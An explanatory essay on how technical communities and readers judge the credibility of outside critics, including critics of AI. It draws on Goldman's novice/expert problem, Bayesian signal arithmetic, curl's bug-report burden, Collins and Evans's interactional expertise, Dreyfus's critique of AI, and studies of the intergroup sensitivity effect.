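# How Technical Communities Judge the Credibility of Outside Critics of AI Systems

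## Why do people judge the critic instead of the criticism?

AI companies, research fields and online forums all receive criticism from outsiders. A stranger claims that a published test score is wrong, or a scientist from another discipline warns that a whole line of work is dangerous, and somebody has to decide whether to take the claim seriously. Very often that person first considers how long the critic has been around, what degree they hold, how they sound and whom they are attacking. The habit is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether an ordinary man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

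Lack of time is a major reason people judge the critic instead of the criticism. The volunteers and staff behind curl, a free data-transfer program used in phones, cars and televisions, accept reports of security flaws from anyone. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2025), wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that three or four of the seven people on the security team look at each report. Each person spends between thirty minutes and three hours on it, or one and a half to twelve hours in total. About 5% of the reports that arrived in the first half of 2025 described a genuine vulnerability.

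Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by May 2026 more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were far better than before, but he was spending almost all his working days on them because someone has to verify even a good report.

Forum readers face a milder form of the same problem. In the comments on *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a post on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one commenter wanted readers to assess posts on their merits and let the voting system sort them. Someone replied that AI-written posts are so long that assessing their merits is "a huge time sink". The curl team can at least check what it receives, but most people who come across a technical criticism of an AI system lack both the training and the access to the model needed to check it.

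An outside critic criticises a system or claim from outside the group that judges the criticism. That group may be a company, a field or a forum, and the same person can be outside one and inside another. A machine learning professor who criticises a company's safety tests is outside the company but inside the field, and may never have posted on the forum where the argument takes place. An engineer who resigns becomes an outsider to the company but keeps the knowledge they gained there.

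Readers have different reasons to doubt different kinds of outsiders. People outside a company lack its internal information, but their salaries don't depend on its reputation. People outside a field may lack the skill, although some acquire interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do its work. Readers have no history with someone new to a forum, but they can infer almost nothing from that about the person's skill or information.

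### How can a novice choose between experts?

Philosophers still discuss this problem in the form Alvin Goldman gave it in *Experts* (2001). He asked whether a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other can have good reason to trust one more than the other, even if the novice has no opinions about the subject firm enough to decide which is right. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman looked for similar evidence about experts and listed five sources: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by qualified people, the experts' interests, and their track records.

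He openly acknowledged the weaknesses of all five. Neil Levy (2024) reassessed them in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* and was much more pessimistic, arguing that it takes expertise to apply any of them well enough to settle an ongoing dispute.

A novice cannot tell whether most of an expert's claims are true. Goldman calls such claims esoteric. But the novice can watch two experts argue, and if one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, that suggests the first knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a real but inconclusive sign of greater knowledge, since a well-coached witness can also sound quick and smooth. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well.

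To weigh agreement among experts, a novice has to know whether they reached their view at least partly on their own. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes, so counting the disciples adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Levy points out that this independence is hard to judge. Scientists properly rely on co-authors, other laboratories and theories they have never tested themselves. Telling this healthy reliance from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field, and people who reject a consensus routinely call it groupthink.

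Credentials partly reflect agreement with a field. Goldman reasons that an institution certifies people once they have mastered the methods, and accepted the basic claims, that its members regard as fundamental. A degree is therefore weak evidence about a critic who thinks the fundamentals are mistaken, since that critic is less likely to have one, whether right or wrong. Levy adds that in long-running disputes both sides can usually produce impressive credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was a willing ally of the campaigners Levy calls merchants of doubt.

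Interests are easier for a novice to discover, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. Bias is harder to spot when a whole field shares it, for instance by overselling its results to win funding, because no one inside the field stands out. Accusations of bias also tend to run both ways. Climate sceptics, criticised for taking industry money, reply that climate scientists live on grants.

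Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, for example, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others do not. However, novices seldom have access to a track record (a juror can't compile one), and how well measured records predict later accuracy is an empirical question. Levy objects that records are often ambiguous. If the new brake pads work, the mechanic can fit brake pads, but the car may not have needed them. Where a record is clear and relevant, he argues, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

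Levy argues that people use the five criteria to extend trust they already have. Each side of the climate dispute respects credentials, but only from the institutions it trusts. He compares a novice who tries to referee such a dispute to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement in someone else's field. By this comparison, an outside critic from another discipline may be trespassing, and a lay reader who judges that critic's credibility is doing something similar without being an expert.

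Levy's case is convincing for disputes in which both sides have money, credentials and practised speakers. But much outside criticism is a bug report or forum post from an unknown person, and the reader only needs to decide whether to spend an hour on it. A clue about the critic can help with that decision even if it is far too weak to settle whether the criticism is right, so it is useful to estimate how much it helps.

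### What is a signal worth?

A credibility signal is any feature of the critic, as opposed to the argument, that people use to decide whether to believe the criticism. How much it should count depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of criticisms of a given kind that turn out to be right. The likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears with correct criticisms divided by how often it appears with incorrect ones, so a signal with a ratio of 1 doesn't help tell them apart.

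Suppose a forum receives 2,000 outside criticisms, of which 100 are right, a base rate of 5%. A signal such as the critic having a relevant job appears with 40% of the correct criticisms and 20% of the incorrect ones, so its likelihood ratio is 2. That gives 40 correct and 380 incorrect criticisms with the signal, so a reader who sees it should put the chance that the critic is right at 40 out of 420, or about 9.5%. A much better signal, one that appears with 50% of the correct criticisms and 1% of the incorrect ones, has a likelihood ratio of 50. It appears with 50 correct criticisms and 19 incorrect ones, which raises the chance to about 72%.

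The odds that a critic is right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Multiplying the odds before seeing a signal by the signal's likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing it. A respectable-looking signal can therefore mislead, because a small chance is still small after it doubles. A reader who believes everyone with the relevant job will be wrong nine times out of ten, and one who ignores everyone without it will reject 60 of the 100 correct criticisms.

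Goldman uses the same ratio to show when another supporter adds nothing. Suppose a critic X believes some claim, and Y agrees with X. The ratio for Y's agreement is

When X already believes a claim, the strength of Y's agreement as further evidence is the probability that Y would agree if the claim were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree if it were false.

If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so Y's agreement does not change the odds that X is right. A hundred more supporters like Y would not change them either. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake, perhaps by running a separate experiment. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that the principle behind this is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A following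 could be informative if, for example, the followers chose their leader for good reasons, but a reader would have to know how they chose.

A signal's likelihood ratio also changes once people learn that the signal counts. HackerOne, the platform through which curl received its reports, lowers a user's reputation score when a project closes their report as not applicable. Stenberg found this useless against newcomers, who could open a new account the following week. He also tried a form that made reporters declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site covering free software, the form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI.

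### When is a critic who is probably wrong worth hearing?

Whether a criticism is worth checking depends on both the chance that the critic is right and the time lost by checking a wrong criticism or ignoring a correct one. Suppose, in another invented example, that checking takes one hour and that ignoring a correct criticism leads to forty hours of repairs. If the chance that the critic is right is p, ignoring the criticism leads to 40 × p hours of repairs on average. Checking is the better choice whenever p is above 1/40, or 2.5%.

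By that standard, the ordinary critic in the forum example, who has a 5% chance of being right, deserves the hour. So does the critic without the relevant job, at 3.8%. Even critics who lack the much stronger signal are just over the threshold, at 2.6%.

The result depends heavily on how long a check takes. At curl's upper figure of twelve hours a report, the threshold for a forty-hour loss is 30%, and a report with a 5% chance of being right is worth opening only if missing it would lead to a loss of more than 240 hours. For software with some thirty billion installations, it easily might. The team also needs enough time to do the checks. Eight reports reached curl in one week of July 2025, which at Stenberg's figures means between 12 and 96 hours of work for a team whose other members do not work on curl full time. Such a team cannot check everything that is worth checking, so it has to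 choose what to open first. A weak signal is good enough for that, even when it is much too weak to justify dismissing a report.

Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the argument about the consequences of error to the most serious warnings. Price, a philosopher who used to direct Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, starts from the ordinary safety rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show why the burden of proof should differ when some errors do more harm than others. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

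Price criticized a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the doomsday warnings with the certainty that such stakes demand, though he took no side on whether they were true. He suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on tolerable risk. He also warned that people who dislike a message tend to attack the messenger's motives, and that a good institution filters those attacks out unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

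One objection is that anyone can then demand attention by naming a large enough disaster. In the arithmetic above, the threshold is the effort of checking a claim divided by the harm of missing a real problem, so a critic who claims a disaster a million times bigger lowers the threshold by a factor of a million without offering any new evidence. Something like this happened at curl, where, Stenberg told LWN, every report arrived labeled "critical".

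Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, a name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay him many times over by magic. Pascal sensibly gives larger promises lower odds, but he admits a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger has the powers and will use them. The mugger then promises a thousand quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected profit is nearly a hundred happy days, so Pascal hands it over. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with research on existential risk, which is much closer to Price's subject.

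David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, describes a trick he calls the naming game. When one person names a frightening possibility, another can name a rival, such as a future in which a dictator called Carol tortures everyone, so they still have to argue about which possibilities are plausible. Richard Yetter-Chappell, whose reasoning about small chances of very high stakes Thorstad was criticising, replied that he did not find such inventions remotely as credible as the claim in dispute, thereby conceding that the argument depends on plausibility.

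A small probability doesn't disqualify a warning that has evidence behind it. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of asteroid defence, which astronomers have pursued for decades against a minute risk that they can estimate from past impacts. Price says the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. He also accepts that any practical answer to the mugging problem has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. This seems right, and it brings back Goldman's problem. Price makes a grave warning harder to dismiss, but someone must still decide whose warnings qualify, and a reader who cannot check the substance has to do so by judging the critic.

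Finding out whether people judge critics well takes two measurements. The first is how much a signal influences people, which an experimenter can measure by showing the same criticism under two different names. The second is the signal's likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the signal is among correct criticisms than among wrong ones. Measuring it requires a large set of criticisms, both correct and wrong, whose outcomes are known. A signal can influence people strongly and still have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which means it gives no information about whether a criticism is correct.

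## Who counts as an expert, and who decides?

Calling someone an outside critic assumes a line between inside and outside, and somebody has to draw it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) used the term "boundary work" for the arguments scientists use to draw that line. Philosophers had long searched for a feature that all science has and nothing else shares. Gieryn pointed out that journal editors reject papers as unscientific, and funders support physicists but not psychics, without an agreed definition of science. He instead studied how scientists describe science when they are competing with someone.

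John Tyndall, who lectured on physics to the Victorian public, competed with both the Church and the engineers for respect and money. He described science as empirical and useful when competing with the Church, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when competing with the engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs were obviously useful. In each case he chose the features that set science apart from his rival. Gieryn does not accuse him of dishonesty, since science has all of these features.

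Scientists also use boundary work to shut out rivals who claim to be scientists. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, George Combe taught phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull show the strength of different mental faculties. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that anatomists had already shown their contempt for it and could not judge it fairly, and he compared himself with Galileo. He never got the university chair he wanted, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Researchers later took up some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a scientist.

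Hamilton had a much better argument against phrenology than the fact that no respectable anatomist supported it. Combe held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. Hamilton measured it and found the opposite, and Combe then said that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. This gave people a reason to reject the doctrine, whatever they thought of Combe. The demand for a respectable supporter showed only that Combe had none, and an early critic who was right would have had none either.

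Gieryn explains how groups draw the line but not where they should draw it. Collins and Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, took on that problem in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They thought scholars in their own discipline had become so good at showing that "expert" is a label people hand out that they could no longer say who deserved it. Governments can't wait for scientists to agree before deciding whether beef is safe to eat, so Collins and Evans treated expertise as a real ability that people gain through experience, with or without a certificate. They distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which some outsiders acquire.

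By their definition, a farmer with no qualifications may be an expert on a particular question, while a distinguished scientist from another speciality counts as a member of the public on that question.

### Can someone talk like an expert without being one?

Collins got the idea of interactional expertise partly from the years he spent among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. He could not do their calculations or build their equipment, but he found himself arguing with them about physics. To test himself, he used an imitation game, in which a judge puts the same questions to a real expert and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how one physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist. Nine more physicists read the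 unlabelled answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and two took Collins for the physicist.

By 2015 Collins was seeing much less of the physicists, and he tried again with eight new questions. Three gravitational-wave physicists answered them, along with three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew his work, and Collins himself. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, so the maximum was 32.

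| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

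The specialists marked Collins almost as highly as they marked each other. They put the astronomers, who had sat through seminars on the subject for years, barely above the social scientists. The marks from the two social scientists with no connection to the subject matter most to anyone judging a technical dispute from outside. They gave everybody between 17 and 20, so they could hardly distinguish a specialist from someone guessing.

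Very few people took part, and the result was not entirely consistent. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers. One gave nearly random marks, and the other picked out the gravitational-wave physicists but put Collins among the outsiders.

Collins's team also tested people who lack an experience that everyone around them has. In *Mind Hacks' What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), the researchers recall that judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, which they attribute to a lifetime of hearing others talk about colour. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) conjecture from such results that someone with enough interactional expertise could match a full practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They did not fully believe this when they began testing blind people to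 find where it failed, and they were surprised to find no such point. They have since conceded that the conjecture may need changes to account for conditions that affect early brain development.

A reviewer objected in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* that the game bars mathematical questions, which would expose a sociologist at once. He would rather have a gravitational-wave paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a fluent sociologist, since the physicist can check a calculation and knows how data can go wrong. The 2015 marks are only a partial answer to his objection, because they show that scientists from neighbouring fields explained the subject badly from memory, while a referee has the paper in hand and weeks to work through it.

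Interactional expertise also becomes outdated. Collins thought the physicists had wrongly answered a question about why one might build a detector underground, but his own answer was the explanation current ten years earlier, which they had since revised. He minded more that he no longer knew whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves had failed to convince the field, published a paper claiming new support for them. To an outsider it looked like respectable, even prize-worthy, physics, but Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. Specialists judge the critic as well, using knowledge of their colleagues that takes years to acquire.

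### What did farmers and patients know that scientists did not?

In early May 1986 heavy rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there and said the ban would last about three weeks. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, and in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) he found that government scientists had based this forecast on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, caesium stays available to plants, so the sheep went on eating it. The government did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

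The farmers knew things that would have helped. To test whether a clay mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, scientists spread it on plots and fenced sheep inside. The farmers told them that hill sheep, which are used to roaming, would lose condition in a pen. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also suggested straw as feed, which the farmers knew their sheep wouldn't eat.

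Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear site where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists told them that the mix of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. According to Wynne, the scientists later accepted that about half of the caesium in the area had come from other sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. But farmers who blamed only Sellafield were wrong, since Chernobyl was a large new source and the government had to restrict sheep in Scotland and Wales too.

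Collins and Evans argue that the farmers had contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded the ministry scientists'. The two kinds of knowledge could be combined if either side could understand the other, so the farmers did not have to learn radiation physics. But the scientists, who were in charge of combining the evidence, showed little interest in understanding the farmers. Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers might have done better with a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself, who could put their objections in terms the scientists found harder to resist.

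*Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how American AIDS activists became their own go-betweens with researchers. In the late 1980s members of ACT UP, a protest group, began teaching themselves virology, immunology and the statistics of clinical trials. They read journals, went to conferences and questioned friendly doctors until researchers found the activists could discuss the science seriously. They also represented the patients researchers needed as volunteers, and they took sides in arguments statisticians were already having about how strict a trial should be.

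AIDS activists' best criticism came from knowing how patients behaved. Researchers wanted tidy trials, which excluded people on other medicines and gave some volunteers a placebo. But desperate patients lied to get in, had their capsules analysed to see whether they were getting the drug, and shared pills with one another. A trial that relied on volunteers following every rule was hard on them and could also produce misleading results. By 1990 activists were sitting on committees of the federal AIDS trials network, and researchers were loosening their entry rules.

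The activists were less reliable about which drugs worked. They helped patients import dextran sulfate from Japan, and researchers then found that the gut barely absorbs it. They also pressed regulators to approve drugs based on laboratory measures, such as immune cell counts, without waiting for evidence that patients lived longer. In 1993 Concorde, a large European trial of the drug AZT, showed that starting treatment early raised those counts without improving three-year survival. Some of the same activists changed their minds, and in 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, opposed approving another drug, saquinavir, before a larger trial had tested it.

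In both cases the outsiders were strongest on matters they dealt with every day, such as how penned sheep behave or how trial volunteers cheat. They did worse on causes they could not measure. The activists got a hearing, while the farmers, who were almost as accurate, largely did not. Learning the language of trials made the activists easier to believe and let them recognise the evidence that they had been wrong.

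### Who sets the question that experts answer?

Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, argues that Collins and Evans take the question for granted and ask only who is competent to answer it. He thinks people who resist official science are often disputing what the issue is, and he does not accept that the farmers he studied were complaining mainly about unrecognised expertise. On his view, officials reduce varied worries about a technology to a question about the size of a risk, then attribute any remaining dissent to ignorance of risk science. One farmer near Sellafield had a brother who worked at the plant. Friends who farmed further away believed the plant was partly to blame, but believing this would have threatened his ties with his family and neighbours, so a better estimate of caesium levels would not have settled the matter for him.

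In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, raised a related objection. She argued that the public supplies facts that experts lack and also tests how officials have framed the problem, and that without this check experts may give advice on the wrong question.

Collins and Evans (2003), in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*, defended their separation of technical from political rights. They argued that citizens are entitled to a say in which questions a government asks and what it does with the answers, but that this does not make them competent to answer the questions. In a later *Nature* essay, reposted by AIDSTruth, Collins gave the example of Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, who said that nobody had proved that antiretroviral drugs reduce mother-to-child transmission of HIV and pointed to scientists who called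 the drugs poisonous. Collins thought Mbeki was logically right but wrong for all practical purposes, because showing that some doubt exists does not tell a government what to do.

The reply works well once people have agreed on a question, such as how long caesium stays in peat, which has an answer that a vote will not change. Wynne's point applies earlier, when people are deciding which question to ask. Ministry scientists were asking how quickly the sheep would become safe to sell, while some of the farmers wanted to know whether the nuclear industry had been honest with them for thirty years. An expert on caesium in sheep has no special authority on the farmers' question.

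### How well did Hubert Dreyfus judge AI?

AI's best-known outside critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher. He was teaching at MIT when he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, had predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus answered that programs for games, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had made quick early gains and then stalled. He argued that people sense which parts of a situation matter without searching through every part, and that they use context to understand ambiguous sentences. He did not think that a digital computer following explicit rules could do the same. He also did boundary work of his own by comparing AI researchers to alchemists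 in his title.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped lead MIT's AI laboratory, replied in 1968 with a long memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He accused Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs he wrote about, in effect saying that Dreyfus lacked even interactional expertise. AI researchers already had a more popular reply. In 1967 Dreyfus had lost to Mac Hack, an MIT chess program, and a newsletter for AI researchers announced the result with the joke that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus.

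Losing to a chess program did count against one thing Dreyfus had written, that no chess program could play even at amateur level. He insisted that he was describing the programs of 1965, not making a forecast. The game had no bearing on Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which failed. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997, almost thirty years after their deadline. Losing at chess is also poor evidence that a person misunderstands how people think, since a weak player could easily be right about that.

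Some insiders came to accept parts of Dreyfus's criticism. Daniel Crevier, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field in 1993, thought that some of it had proved correct and that researchers might have acted on it sooner if Dreyfus had been less aggressive. His criticism of programs that relied on hand-written rules held up for decades. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules one by one, but it never produced the general understanding he hoped for.

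Dreyfus's broader claim has held up far less well. He argued in 1967 and in later books that computers would never have humanlike intelligence without bodies that could move about and experience the world as people do. Lenat responded by citing the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth and yet spoke fluently. Collins and Evans recall that Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies but still held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not grow up in a society.

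Language models have now overturned much of what both men said. They run on digital computers and have no bodies, but they handle ambiguous sentences and context fluently, having learned from huge amounts of text instead of hand-written rules. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) reports how experts marked models' answers on Collins's own subject, gravitational waves. ChatGPT 5.1 scored between six and nine out of ten on four questions, such as whether anyone had detected the waves. A second model, which drew on ten papers from viXra, an online archive popular with fringe theorists, never scored above two. The questions were much easier than those Collins faced in 2015. Still, the low marks fit his account of language rather well, because the second model had picked up the language of the wrong community.

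Dreyfus's training covered human thought, and his best argument was that people don't think by running through lists of rules. He went wrong when he extended that argument to what any digital computer could ever do. Machines did not have to work as people do, and his philosophy could not rule out a method that nobody had yet made to work.

### Do coders or safety researchers know more about AI risk?

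The dispute about whether advanced AI could be catastrophic is a successor to the quarrel over Dreyfus. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists objections to warnings of catastrophe, including that AI safety researchers do not write code. It also lists insults, including "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious" and, half a century after Dreyfus, "alchemists". In 2009 a panel of AI researchers expressed scepticism about the "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors".

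Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues that expertise in building AI is not expertise in its safety, just as someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put the emergency exits. AI researchers also have careers and stock options that depend on the technology. Yampolskiy does boundary work too, discounting the opinions of web developers and psychologists and calling people who reject every concern "deniers", a word he takes from the argument over climate change.

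His comparison is partly fair, but fire engineers have centuries of burned buildings to learn from. Yampolskiy accepts that superintelligent systems do not exist and that nobody can test their safety. By Collins and Evans's definition, nobody has contributory expertise in controlling them. Safety researchers can have that expertise in testing today's models, and many of them write code. The coding objection is strongest against a critic who makes claims about how a particular model works, but it has little force against one who finds a gap in a company's safety argument or doubts that competing companies will slow down.

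Wynne's complaint applies here too, because the parties disagree about which question the experts should be answering. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, regards talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that AI already causes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and find it weak. For example, they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the surge of investment in AI, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. That is a reasonable answer to a claim about causes, but it leaves open which harms deserve attention first, and neither coders nor safety researchers have special authority to decide that.

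Each side is accusing the other of epistemic trespassing, the charge that Levy extended to novices. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), applies it to experts who judge questions in another field without the evidence or skills that field requires. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine, is a standard example. Ballantyne thinks trespassers should usually be much less confident than they are. He accepts that skills sometimes carry over between fields, but he wants a reason to believe they have done so in the case at hand. He also notes that many questions need evidence from several fields, so an expert in only one of them is trespassing on the rest.

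The question of whether AI endangers humanity involves machine learning, computer security, economics, politics and philosophy. A philosopher who claims to know what a neural network can never learn is trespassing outside their field, and so is an engineer who claims that regulation will fail or that a machine has a mind. Collins and Evans give a reason to expect both to be overconfident. Scientists just outside a speciality tend to be more certain about its results than the specialists are, because they hear a simplified account and not the arguments behind it.

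In Cybernetic Forests' *The Computer Science Fetish*, an AI critic describes being misled by someone who spoke with authority outside their field. This person, who claimed to be a computer scientist at a Berkeley AI laboratory, had mocked the critic's talk online for using outdated language. The critic panicked and searched for the technical point they thought they had missed. When the two argued about whether language models can express intent, the person answered that "one simply takes the intentional stance". That phrase comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. It is a way of interpreting a system, and working in an AI laboratory gives nobody special authority on it. The critic adds that someone who works on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, can also speak as a "computer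 scientist" about language models, and listeners can't tell from the title which field the speaker works in.

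## Does criticism from a newcomer count for less?

Length of membership is one of the easiest things to find out about a critic. A forum profile shows when somebody joined, and colleagues know who started last month, but a stranger may not know what a compiler engineer understands about language models. In 2007 the psychologist Matthew Hornsey, with Grice, Jetten, Paulsen and Callan, published experiments on whether length of membership changes how people receive criticism.

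PsyBlog's *How Newcomers Can Influence Established Groups* describes how 187 health professionals read identically worded criticism of the hospital where they worked. Some believed the critic had worked there for three weeks, others for eighteen years. Staff who thought the critic was a newcomer found the criticism less constructive, agreed less with its suggestions and reacted more negatively.

Hornsey's team then recruited 217 members of an online gaming community and showed them a supposed chat-site extract criticising their game. The criticism was again received less well from a newcomer than from an old-timer. The researchers also varied how the critic talked about a group he used to belong to. Readers found the criticism more legitimate when he distanced himself from that group, whether he was a newcomer or an old-timer.

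Readers discount a newcomer's criticism because they doubt his attachment to the group, and he can ease that doubt by turning away from a former group. Three weeks is very little time to learn how a hospital works, so the staff may have had a decent reason to trust the veteran. But readers in the gaming case seem to have judged loyalty more than knowledge, since a player's feelings about a previous community are almost no evidence of how well he knows the game. At most, lingering fondness for a rival might give him a motive to exaggerate.

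### Why do groups resist outsiders?

*It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) compared how people respond to criticism of their group from fellow members and from outsiders. People take the same words worse from an outsider, which psychologists call the intergroup sensitivity effect.

People may discount outsiders' criticism because they assume outsiders don't know what they are talking about. Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, ran three experiments to test whether people resist outside criticism because of concern for the group's identity or because of how they judge the critic. The University of Queensland (2004) reported Hornsey's finding that Australians were just as defensive towards foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years as towards those who had never visited. If Australians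 had been discounting foreigners for ignorance, they should have been less defensive towards those who had lived there. Hornsey attributed the defensiveness to suspicion about the critics' motives.

Members who have broken a group's norms can lose the benefit of belonging when they criticise it. Tarrant and Campbell (2007), in *Responses to Within-Group Criticism*, asked people to respond to criticism from fellow members who had either followed or broken one of the group's norms. Criticising the group did more damage to the norm-breakers' reputations. Participants were also more sensitive to the norm-breakers' comments when those comments were praise, so they were objecting partly to the speaker. In one of the two studies, past behaviour mattered only to participants who identified strongly with the group.

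Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, judged the classic studies "largely underpowered", meaning that they had too few participants to measure the effect reliably. Most had also relied on questionnaires, where a hostile answer has no consequences for the person giving it. They found the effect again in a larger experiment that they had registered in advance. FORRT's *Beyond motivated reasoning*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this experiment as a successful replication of earlier work on hostile reactions to outside critics.

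Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, extended the test to 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. Each participant read four short comments describing the people of a country as difficult to work with, two about the participant's own country and two about another. The researchers randomly attributed each comment to someone from the country it criticised or to a foreigner.

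Participants rated the comments and then decided how many bonus lottery tickets, up to twelve, the commenter deserved. They received five tickets plus half the number they gave, so anyone who punished a commenter by giving fewer tickets also received fewer.

| Reaction | Preference for the insider when the comment was about the participant's own country | Preference for the insider when the comment was about another country |
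|---|---|---|
| Finding the comment constructive | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Feeling threatened by it | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Opinion of the commenter | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Anger at the commenter | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Lottery tickets awarded | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Each figure is the average gap between a person's reactions to the insider and to the foreigner, divided by the gap's standard deviation, which measures how much it varied from person to person. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a figure of 0.20 means that about 58% of people favoured the insider, and 0.32 means about 63%. These are small effects, and a large minority treated the foreigner at least as well. For some reactions, the target of the comment mattered much more than who wrote it. Whether the comment attacked the participant's own country accounted for about 9% of the variation in anger, compared with about 1% for who wrote it.

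The right-hand column doesn't fit well with the idea that people are defending their own group. Canadian and Japanese participants also gave fewer tickets to a foreigner who had criticised a third country, though Chinese participants did not. How strongly people identified with their own nation made no clear difference to these results. Thürmer and McCrea propose instead that people follow a general norm against criticising a group from outside, and punish whoever breaks it.

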